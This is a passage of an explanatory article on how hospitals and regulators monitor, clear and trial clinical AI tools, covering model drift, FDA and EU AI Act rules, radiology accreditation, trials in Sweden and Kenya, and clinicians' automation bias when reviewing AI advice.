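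The University of Pennsylvania Health System uses an algorithm that estimates cancer patients' risk of death and prompts their doctors to discuss treatment and end-of-life preferences. A routine check found that during the COVID-19 pandemic the algorithm became 7 percentage points worse at predicting which patients would die. Ravi Parikh, who led the 2022 study of this decline, told KFF Health News that the tool had failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one. Those conversations might have spared some patients unnecessary chemotherapy. Parikh believes other algorithms also became less accurate during the pandemic, and says many institutions do not routinely monitor theirs.

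A decline of that size is hard to detect quickly. Suppose a model once identified 50% of the patients who went on to die and now identifies 43%. In a hospital with 100 such deaths a month, chance alone often moves the monthly figure by five points, so one bad month is weak evidence of a decline. Over six months and 600 deaths, chance typically moves the figure by only two points, and the decline becomes clear.

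The hospital also has to wait for outcomes. If the model predicts death within six months, the hospital can't fully score January's predictions until July. Collecting six months of predictions and waiting for the last outcomes takes a year, so a fault that began in January might not become clear until December.

Hospitals can get earlier warnings by monitoring the inputs and predictions. If the share of patients flagged as high-risk doubles in a week, or a blood test disappears from the records, staff can investigate the same day. But many such changes are harmless, and a new treatment may change outcomes for otherwise similar patients without changing the inputs.

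### When a useful alert looks like a false alarm

Monitoring is also difficult when the model works. If clinicians respond to an alert and prevent the predicted event, the record shows a patient who was flagged and stayed well, just as it would after a false alarm.

In an invented example, a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of the flagged patients and 10 of the others would deteriorate. The staff treat every flagged patient and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating.

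| | Before the alerts went live | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorated | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorated | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of deteriorating patients who were flagged | 80% | 50% |

The model has not changed, and 30 patients have benefited, but its sensitivity appears to have fallen from 80% to 50%, and the share of its alerts that are right appears to have fallen from 40% to 10%. If developers retrain it on the new records, it will learn that patients like these are at low risk, just as the pneumonia model learned that asthma was protective.

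A model's alerts can also make it seem more accurate than it is. Doctors who receive an alert may order more tests and find mild disease that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, so more alerts are counted as correct.

A hospital could separate these effects by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients and tracking their outcomes. Doctors who believe the alerts help will object. Without such a group, analysts have to estimate what would have happened to the treated patients, using assumptions that the records can't confirm. A silent run before release is therefore also valuable because it may be the last chance to measure the model's accuracy before the model starts to influence outcomes.

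### What monitoring costs

Auditing two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work at Stanford, according to Nigam Shah, chief data scientist of Stanford Health Care. At that rate, auditing 50 models once would take nearly 2,900 hours, well over a year's work for one person. A large hospital has the staff for this, but a small one probably does not. A single audit also will not catch drift that begins the following month.

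Experts interviewed by KFF Health News suggested having one AI system monitor another while a person watches both, but acknowledged that this would cost even more. Shah asked whether AI would still be viable if it raised the cost of care by a hypothetical 20%. The question is fair, since the case for many of these products depends on savings.

Tools built on language models take more work to monitor because their answers to the same question can vary, and a monitor who asks each question only once would miss this. A team at Mass General Brigham in Boston tested a program for finding articles about DNA variants and got different results for the same question within a short period.

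### FDA clearance

In the United States, the FDA decides whether companies may sell software that counts as a medical device. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). None appeared to use generative AI, the kind that produces new text or images in response to a request.

Most AI medical devices cleared by the FDA went through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk products. The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, in its intended use, technology and performance testing. The FDA can demand a good deal of testing under this standard, but showing equivalence doesn't guarantee a limit on the device's error for the next patient. Manufacturers of high-risk devices have to supply clinical evidence, but few AI devices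 are classed as high-risk. Few cleared AI devices have gone through a trial of their effect on patients' health.

In October 2025, the radiology software company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to exempt four types of imaging software from this review under certain conditions, with manufacturers planning their own monitoring after release. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency looked at every submission over several years for one type of detection or diagnosis software and found that it had put all of them on hold, each partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers had already won authorisation for similar products. A hold is a request for more information, not a finding that a device is unsafe, but these holds show that experienced companies regularly submitted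 tests that the reviewers found inadequate.

The company had also argued that radiologists would readily notice if the software got worse. The FDA answered that the true diagnosis may not be known until after the software has contributed to a wrong one. On a screening mammogram, for example, a doctor often can't tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) reports that the agency also cited the limits of monitoring after release. Outcomes arrive too late for monitoring to catch every problem promptly, which is a good reason to keep a test before sale.

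### Plans for updating a model

The FDA evaluates a device at one point and assumes that it will stay largely the same. Developers often want to retrain learned models, but a significant change normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid a new submission by agreeing on the changes with the FDA in advance.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that such a plan contain a description of the intended changes, the method for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without asking again. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) created a category of moderate-risk device for imaging software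 that comes with such a plan.

These plans let a manufacturer respond to drift sooner, which suits a technology that needs regular correction, but their value depends on the agreed tests. If a plan requires only that a retrained network match the old one's average accuracy on familiar images, the manufacturer could miss a loss of accuracy on images from an unfamiliar type of camera.

### Decision-support software

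Some software for doctors needs no FDA review at all. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes programs that meet four conditions:

1. The program does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records.
3. It supports a healthcare professional's decisions or offers recommendations.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional need not rely mainly on the program.

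The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains how the agency applies these conditions. It also confirms that the FDA's existing policies still cover software that counts as a device, including software for patients and caregivers.

A network that reads chest X-rays still needs review because it fails the first condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. According to AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, a program that estimates future cardiovascular risk from established data such as blood pressure and smoking history can be exempt, but it becomes a regulated device if it uses unvalidated inputs or predicts an imminent event.

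The FDA's 2026 guidance is more lenient than the previous version toward programs that give a single recommendation. The agency now does not intend to enforce its device rules against these programs when only one option is "clinically appropriate" and they meet the other conditions. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the FDA does not define that phrase. Programs that wrongly present one treatment as the only reasonable choice may be the ones that most need an outside check.

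The agency issued the guidance without first asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. They also note that the guidance does not specifically mention AI, although the commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation.

The fourth condition is hard for neural networks to meet. A doctor can review a recommendation that cites a guideline and the patient's kidney function, but can't review millions of weights. A language model can list reasons for its answer, but a plausible list may not describe how the model reached that answer. The doctor can still check the reasons against the patient's record, so the exemption moves much of the work of catching errors from the regulator to the doctor.

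### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs an independent assessment before sale. Manufacturers of high-risk systems have to manage risks, keep logs, make human oversight possible and use data that are sufficiently representative of the people and places the system is for. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions and keep collecting data on its performance after sale. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs will distort what it learns later. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no number. This is sensible for a law that covers so many products, but it leaves the difficult judgement to the manufacturer and the assessor.

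These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them by a year, to August 2, 2028, partly because the technical standards that manufacturers would use to comply were late. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately from regulated products, they take effect on December 2, 2027.

Devices on the market before the 2028 date will come under the new duties only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except for systems intended for public authorities, which have until August 2030 to comply. A network that a company sells in July 2028 and never alters could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, although the older law on medical devices would still cover it. A model can still drift when its design stays the same, because its patients will change.

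The Act applies alongside that older law. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that lawmakers considered giving medical devices a looser connection to the Act but decided against it. Team-NB, an association of organisations that certify devices in Europe, says manufacturers will go through one combined assessment under both laws. The European Commission may remove duplicate duties where the device law gives equal protection.

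This arrangement may change again. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on a reform of the device law, though this position is not yet law. *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, in Pharmazeutische Zeitung, describes the reform as making approval simpler. The same day, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, so it has an interest in keeping them, but its concern is similar to the FDA's reasons for refusing the radiology exemption.

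### Accreditation for hospitals that use imaging AI

The FDA and the AI Act deal mainly with products, but many failures depend on where and how a hospital uses them. The American College of Radiology (ACR), a professional body, has begun to set standards for hospitals and clinics. Its *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) describes guidance under which each site keeps a list of its AI tools and their versions, tests each tool locally before use, watches for drift and decides in advance when to stop using a tool. Deciding in advance is useful because a hospital that has set no limit can keep delaying the decision while it collects more data.

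On December 1, 2026, the American College of Radiology announced an accreditation programme for radiology facilities that use AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The assessment will include local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and will cover some software that the FDA does not regulate. The college's leaders had argued for accreditation because products can perform differently in practice than in tests before sale, as Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* reported. The programme has no results yet. Accreditation can show that a hospital has a sound procedure for finding errors, but this does not establish that the errors are few.

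The college also runs a registry, Assess-AI, that collects AI results from many sites and lets each compare its figures with national ones. It covers a dozen uses, including detecting bleeding in the brain and blood clots in the lungs. If a hundred hospitals using the same version each contribute 300 cases and nobody finds a serious error, the combined 30,000 cases are enough, by the rule of three, to support a claim that the rate of serious errors is under 1 in 10,000.

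But someone has to be able to find the errors. The registry uses a language model to extract the findings from each radiologist's report, then measures how often the AI tool agrees with them. This is much cheaper than having experts reread every scan, and sites can investigate the disagreements. But if the radiologist saw the tool's output before writing the report, the report is not an independent check, and a bleed that both missed counts as agreement.

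## Trials of the effect on patients, and the comparison with drugs and doctors

A randomised trial can test whether a hospital's use of a model makes patients healthier, which a high rate of agreement between the model and radiologists does not show. Researchers assign patients or clinicians by chance to care with or without the model, then compare what happens to the patients. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the model. Researchers have tested drugs this way for decades. The main reply to the argument against using models that carry no guarantee of accuracy is that they can be tested the same way.

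### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London gave this reply in 2019. Ratti and Zuchowski (2026), in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, trace it to features that drugs and neural networks share. Doctors often know only that people who take a drug tend to recover. There may be no theory that explains why, and nobody can follow the drug's effects step by step through the body. The association a network finds between an image's pixels and pneumonia has the same weaknesses.

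Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and researchers are still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have sometimes misled doctors. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer with very extensive operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that they were wrong.

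London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that patients suffer when doctors put explanation first. His reasoning also applies to the demand for a proof or an error bound. If a trial shows that patients do better with a model than without it, a health service has a good reason to use the model, even if no one can explain how the network works or prove a limit on its errors.

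Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, object that accuracy scores alone cannot make a system reliable. Their example is a Google network that detected diabetic eye disease with about 90% accuracy on sharp, well-lit, centred photographs. In working clinics, many photographs were blurred, dark or off-centre, and the network did much worse on them or could not read them. This is a good objection to relying on laboratory results. It has less force against London, who wants trials against ordinary care before a model goes into routine use, because a trial in those clinics would have exposed the problem.

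A trial can also settle some disputes about whether doctors need to understand how a model works. A less accurate model that they understand might lead to better care than a more accurate one that they ignore or misuse. Researchers can find out by testing both on patients.

### From a good record to the next patient

A model's good record does not by itself tell a doctor what to believe about the patient in the room. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to close this gap with a theory called computational reliabilism. It holds that a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can show that a process is reliable:

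- tests of the program against known solutions and real data
- checks that its results do not depend on arbitrary features of the model
- a history of successes and failures with similar programs
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma doubt that explanations alone could give people reason to trust a network. The software that explains a network's output usually works in ways that nobody can fully follow either, so its users need a reason to trust it too.

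Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They argue that staff may trust a particular dose because the program is reliable. But being right "most of the time" is a weak standard for a dose. The insulin program that is right 999 times in 1,000 easily meets it, and a doctor could justifiably believe each of its doses and still be wrong to give them unchecked.

Durán and Jongsma themselves deny that justified belief is enough for action, though for a different reason. Suppose a reliable program predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of sepsis. Both wanting to be safe, one doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Choosing between these responses to the same prediction requires judging which risk is more acceptable.

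### What carries over from drug development

Ratti and Zuchowski argue that the useful comparison between drugs and models is in how people gather evidence about them. This is their answer to the objection that a drug stays the same molecule, while developers update models and hospitals change the data that go into them. Drug developers test a molecule at a certain dose and schedule, in patients with a certain diagnosis, and look for the limits beyond which it stops helping. Ratti and Zuchowski, following London and Jonathan Kimmelman, call the resulting information an "intervention ensemble".

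They propose an equivalent for models, a "learning ensemble". It records the conditions under which the developers built and tested the model, including its users, equipment and data. It also records how well the model performed, overall and in subgroups, and what the output is for. This information helps people judge whether the model is reliable in its original setting, and it lets another hospital check whether its own conditions are similar enough. A doctor does much the same on finding that a drug trial excluded pregnant women.

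It is hard to know which conditions to record when testing a network. Doctors usually have some idea of what changes a drug's effect, such as kidney function or other medicines, but a network's accuracy may depend on something nobody thought of, such as the hour at which staff take blood. A training set can therefore be complete by every known standard and still omit a condition that affects the network's accuracy.

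Ratti and Zuchowski also reinterpret the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. They think it shows that developers should ask whether records of treated patients can show who is safe to send home, not that hospitals need readable models. Developers can ask this question without reading the model. But the readable rules showed them which patients were in danger, which the answer to this question would not have done.

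Another of their cases shows why theory still matters. A 2020 study reported that a learned model could identify cancers from traces of microbial DNA with 95% to 100% accuracy. Other researchers later showed that much of the supposedly microbial DNA was probably human. One clue was that the model relied on microbes nobody had found in people. The accuracy figures alone did not reveal the mistake, because the data behind them were faulty.

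A trial also measures only an average effect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients with an infection would die without a drug. The drug saves 25 of them but causes a fatal reaction in five patients who would otherwise have lived, so 80 die. A trial can show the fall from 100 to 80, but not which patients the drug saved or killed. A doctor therefore cannot promise the next patient that the drug is safe, or that a model is safe for them because it improves results on average.

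This limit applies equally to drugs and models, so it can't justify rejecting only models. Drugs do have a practical advantage, because a doctor can often see a rash or a fall in blood pressure and stop the treatment, whereas a tumour that a model misses may give no sign for months. Models are also less stable than drugs, but the difference is one of degree. An antibiotic can stop working as bacteria evolve resistance, although the molecule is unchanged. Resistance usually spreads over years, while a software update can change a model's behaviour overnight.

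### How often clinicians are wrong

Doctors have no error bound either, and some of their error rates are high. In the group without AI in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and screening found 73.8% of the cancers diagnosed before the next round or within about two years. The rest may not all have been mistakes, because some may have grown after the mammogram.

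Errors also seem common in primary care. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Independent physicians reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. When clinicians had help from a language model, the physicians found 16% fewer diagnostic errors, which meant one error avoided in every 18.1 visits. The rate without help must then have been:

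(1/18.1) / 0.16 ≈ 35% of visits

Most of Kenya's primary care clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, so the figure may not apply to doctors. It also includes any cases where the clinician reached a sensible diagnosis but recorded it badly. Still, a model that was wrong in 20% of such visits might be an improvement.

### When every hospital has the same model

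A model and a doctor with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm. Suppose two doctors each miss 10% of the cases of a disease and their mistakes are unrelated. A patient with the disease who sees both has a 1% chance that both miss it. If two hospitals instead run the same model on the same image, and the model also misses 10% of cases, the second answer will normally repeat the first, and the chance of a miss stays at 10%. In practice doctors tend to find the same cases difficult, so a second doctor helps less than this calculation suggests, but usually more than a second copy of the model.

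When hospitals share a model, its errors can also harm patients at many of them at once. If 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance per year of a failure that harms 50 patients, the expected harm is 50 patients a year. If the failures are unrelated, more than four hospitals will very rarely fail in the same year. If all 100 depend on one model and a faulty update causes the failure, an average of 99 years in 100 pass without harm, and 5,000 patients are hurt in the other year. The average harm is the same, but a health system can cope with 50 injured patients far more easily than with 5,000. Hundreds of hospitals used Epic's first sepsis model and were exposed to the same set of errors.

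On the other hand, a developer who finds a shared error can correct it everywhere at once, so a common model is most dangerous where nobody is looking for its errors. Doctors can also share a mistake, because they learn from the same textbooks, and changing the habits of thousands of them may take years. The overly extensive breast operations were an error of this kind and lasted for decades.

### Breast screening in Sweden

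The Swedish MASAI trial is the largest test of AI on patients described here. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI estimated each woman's risk and marked suspicious areas on the mammograms. One radiologist read each low-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

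The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round. The rate of cancers found at screening in the table below is calculated from the published sensitivity and interval cancer rate.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
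| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they narrowly succeeded. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the 12% reduction clinically relevant. A real reduction of that size would be clinically relevant, but this one could easily be due to chance.

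The evidence that AI reduces radiologists' work is better. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* cites earlier results in which AI cut their reading by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%, without increasing false positives. (The headline is wrong, since an interval cancer is by definition one that screening did not find.) A screening service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the system on these figures.

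Screening with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably have gone undetected for at least two years without AI. Finding them early may save lives, but some may never have caused symptoms, in which case those women were treated unnecessarily. Screening with AI was also more sensitive for invasive cancers, which makes early detection more likely to be useful, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

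Miranda Gómez also points out that the trial covered one country, one AI system and one type of mammography machine, with fairly experienced radiologists. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. The final results appeared more than four years after the first women joined. A hospital that buys a later version has to assume it works at least as well as the one tested.

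### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health's program, AI Consult, runs in the background while a clinician writes notes. It sends the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician may ignore a yellow signal but has to open a red one before continuing, and still makes every decision.

The study by Korom and colleagues, many of whom work for Penda or OpenAI, covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the AI program made 13% fewer treatment errors and also fewer diagnostic errors. But when staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewers also judged errors from the notes alone, and a program that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was.

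Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial to test whether patients benefited (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Between April and July 2025, they randomly gave the program to 52 of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics. An expert panel decided which patients had a treatment failure within 14 days. There were 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the other group (2.0%).

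The raw rates are slightly misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the program and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the program, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any real effect is probably modest.

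The notes did improve, in that reviewers were more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used the program. This may have made so little difference to patients partly because about 98% of them avoided treatment failure even without the program. Most errors in the notes evidently did no serious harm within two weeks, so a fall in those errors is weak evidence that harm fell too.

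An average can also hide a large benefit to one person. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer in Nairobi who heard an unusual sound in an infant's chest and, prompted by AI Consult, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer says she would otherwise have sent the child home. Such a defect might not cause a treatment failure within 14 days, so the trial's main outcome could miss the benefit of finding it.

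The trial could also have missed rare harms. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the program's red alerts and rated 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewers attributed none of the deaths or hospital admissions to the program. But with no such event among 4,693 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,600, by the rule of three. Penda handles more than 1,000 visits a day, so that rate would mean over 200 serious harms a year. Nothing suggests that the rate is this high, but the trial was too small to rule it out.

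Deaths and hospital admissions are the outcomes that matter most, and they were too rare to compare usefully, with 14 patients affected in the AI group and 17 in the other. A common rule of thumb gives the number of patients a trial needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

patients per group ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here *p* is the average rate of the outcome and *d* is the difference between the groups. Detecting a fall from 0.4% to 0.3% takes about 56,000 patients per group. Agweyu and colleagues cited simulations that also showed that more than 100,000 patients were needed, and they decided not to extend the trial.

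Developers have released several generations of models since GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues therefore describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time. A newer model might help patients more, but it could also make different mistakes, and Penda would need another trial to find out.

### How many cleared devices have had a trial

London's argument justifies using a model that has passed careful tests on patients, but few of the AI devices on sale in the United States have publicly documented tests of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues looked for trials of every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025 (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, PLOS Digital Health, August 2026).

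| | Devices | Share of all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Trial results posted in the registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results published in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main outcome centred on patients | 3 | 0.2% |

A prospective trial follows patients from the start of the study onwards rather than relying on old records. Patient-centred outcomes include death, serious illness, hospital admission and quality of life. For 28 of the 34 devices, the trial's main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

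The researchers searched in three steps:

1. A program searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the names of devices and manufacturers together with words such as "mortality" and "readmission".
2. Another program collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's public summaries of the devices.
3. The researchers used those numbers to find published results.

This method can easily miss trials. If a company or university ran a trial after the FDA had cleared the device, the FDA's summary would probably not contain the trial's number. The PubMed search could miss a paper that described the software without naming the product, or one that measured an outcome outside the list, such as interval cancers. Some summaries were unavailable, and companies may have kept studies private. The last row counts only the three devices with trials whose main outcome was patient-centred, so a trial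 that recorded deaths only as a secondary outcome would not count.

Two other reviews suggest that the search missed some trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found 49 (about 7%) whose summaries described prospective data collection. Only six reported a randomised trial. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, 8.6% of devices had a formal clinical trial. These reviews may have counted unregistered studies, so the percentages are not directly comparable. The search also overcounted, because Abulibdeh and colleagues' own table classifies four of the 34 trials as retrospective. The true number of tested devices is probably higher than 34, but trials were rare in all three reviews.

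*FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) notes that the count does not show that the other devices are unsafe or ineffective. Not every device needs a trial that measures deaths. A test of accuracy may be enough for software that only measures the size of a heart chamber faster than a technician can. It may not be enough for a device that changes who gets treatment, because about half of the drugs that reach the final stage of trials fail there despite promising earlier results. If AI devices fail as often, many of those in use do not help patients, and hospitals have no way to tell which.

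Abulibdeh and colleagues propose that manufacturers run trials with at least 2,000 patients at several hospitals after a device is cleared. That would be a great improvement on current practice, but 2,000 patients are too few for many outcomes. By the same rule of thumb, a trial with 1,000 patients in each group has a good chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from about 4.7% to 2.3%, but few drugs or devices halve the number of deaths. Larger trials take longer and cost more, and the manufacturer may have replaced the tested version by the time they finish.

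## Whether a clinician's review catches the errors

Few models have had trials of that size, so hospitals usually rely on a doctor to check each output before anyone acts on it. The value of this check depends on how many of the model's errors the doctor catches and how often the doctor overrules the model when it is right.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases. If the reviewer catches 70% of these errors, 0.6% of all outputs are still wrong when they reach patients. Plausible errors are harder to spot, and if the reviewer catches only 30% of the model's errors for that reason, the figure rises to 1.4%.

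Reviewers also add errors by changing outputs that were right. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and o the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules. The share of final decisions that are wrong is:

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × o

Here is the same example with a reviewer who overrules 1% of correct outputs:

| Share of errors caught | Model errors that get through | Errors the reviewer adds | Total |
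|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.60% | 0.98% | 1.58% |
| 30% | 1.40% | 0.98% | 2.38% |

In the second row, review raises the error rate above the model's own 2%. A reviewer who catches 30% of the errors lowers the error rate only if they overrule fewer than about 0.6% of correct outputs. This limit becomes stricter as models improve. If the model is wrong in 0.2% of cases, even a reviewer who catches 70% of its errors must overrule fewer than about one in 700 correct outputs to lower the error rate.

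The formula counts all errors equally. A hospital may still want the review if the errors it catches are more serious than those it adds, as when a doctor spots a missed cancer but also orders a few unnecessary repeat scans. But review takes a lot of time. Checking 1,000 outputs for one minute each takes almost 17 hours, and a reviewer who catches 30% of the 20 errors among them finds six.

A catch rate of 30% is realistic for some tasks. Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). For each error, 13 to 15 physicians failed to deal with it adequately, so only 25% to 35% caught it (epocrates, *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors*, 2025). The physicians sent 35% to 45% of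 the faulty drafts unedited, and 75% of them considered the drafts safe.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. They measure it in medicine by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

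| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, so the gap between the columns may overstate the harm from wrong ones. A product that was wrong 30% of the time would also be unusually bad. But radiologists wouldn't necessarily do better with a more accurate product. AHRQ warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

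In a randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, training in the limits of AI did not protect doctors from errors in its advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. About 70% of participants used the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

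Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

In another experiment, reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most of the physicians gave these patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them. Physicians who thought the AI less reliable were just as likely to follow it.

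Distrusting a particular recommendation doesn't reliably stop a clinician from accepting it either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a study by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice, and more on correct advice than on wrong advice. Automation bias therefore varies with the task and the person, so a hospital can't assume its clinicians will catch errors at the rate measured somewhere else.

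These experiments measure what happens when the advice is wrong, so they do not show that AI advice harms patients overall. A product that is usually right may prevent more errors than it causes. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. The researchers conclude that such software can help, especially inexperienced clinicians, but only if it is highly accurate.

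### Doctors who don't use good advice

The best-known evidence of the opposite loss is a trial from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All of them could use their usual sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders, who did not know who had GPT-4, scored each physician's possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps.

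The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it failed to use much of the help it could have provided.

*AI in Medicine*, an essay critical of medical AI research, objects that the trial had a sample of six and used an arbitrary scale. The first objection is partly fair, because although the trial included 50 physicians, the chatbot alone was scored on three attempts at the same six cases. The confidence interval for its lead over physicians working without it ran from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had also refined the chatbot's instructions beforehand, while the physicians had to write their own. Only eight of the 50 physicians used such tools every week.

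GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the same pattern has appeared with a newer model. In the NOHARM study, physicians with access to GPT-5.4 left out many of its good recommendations and scored below many AI systems working alone.

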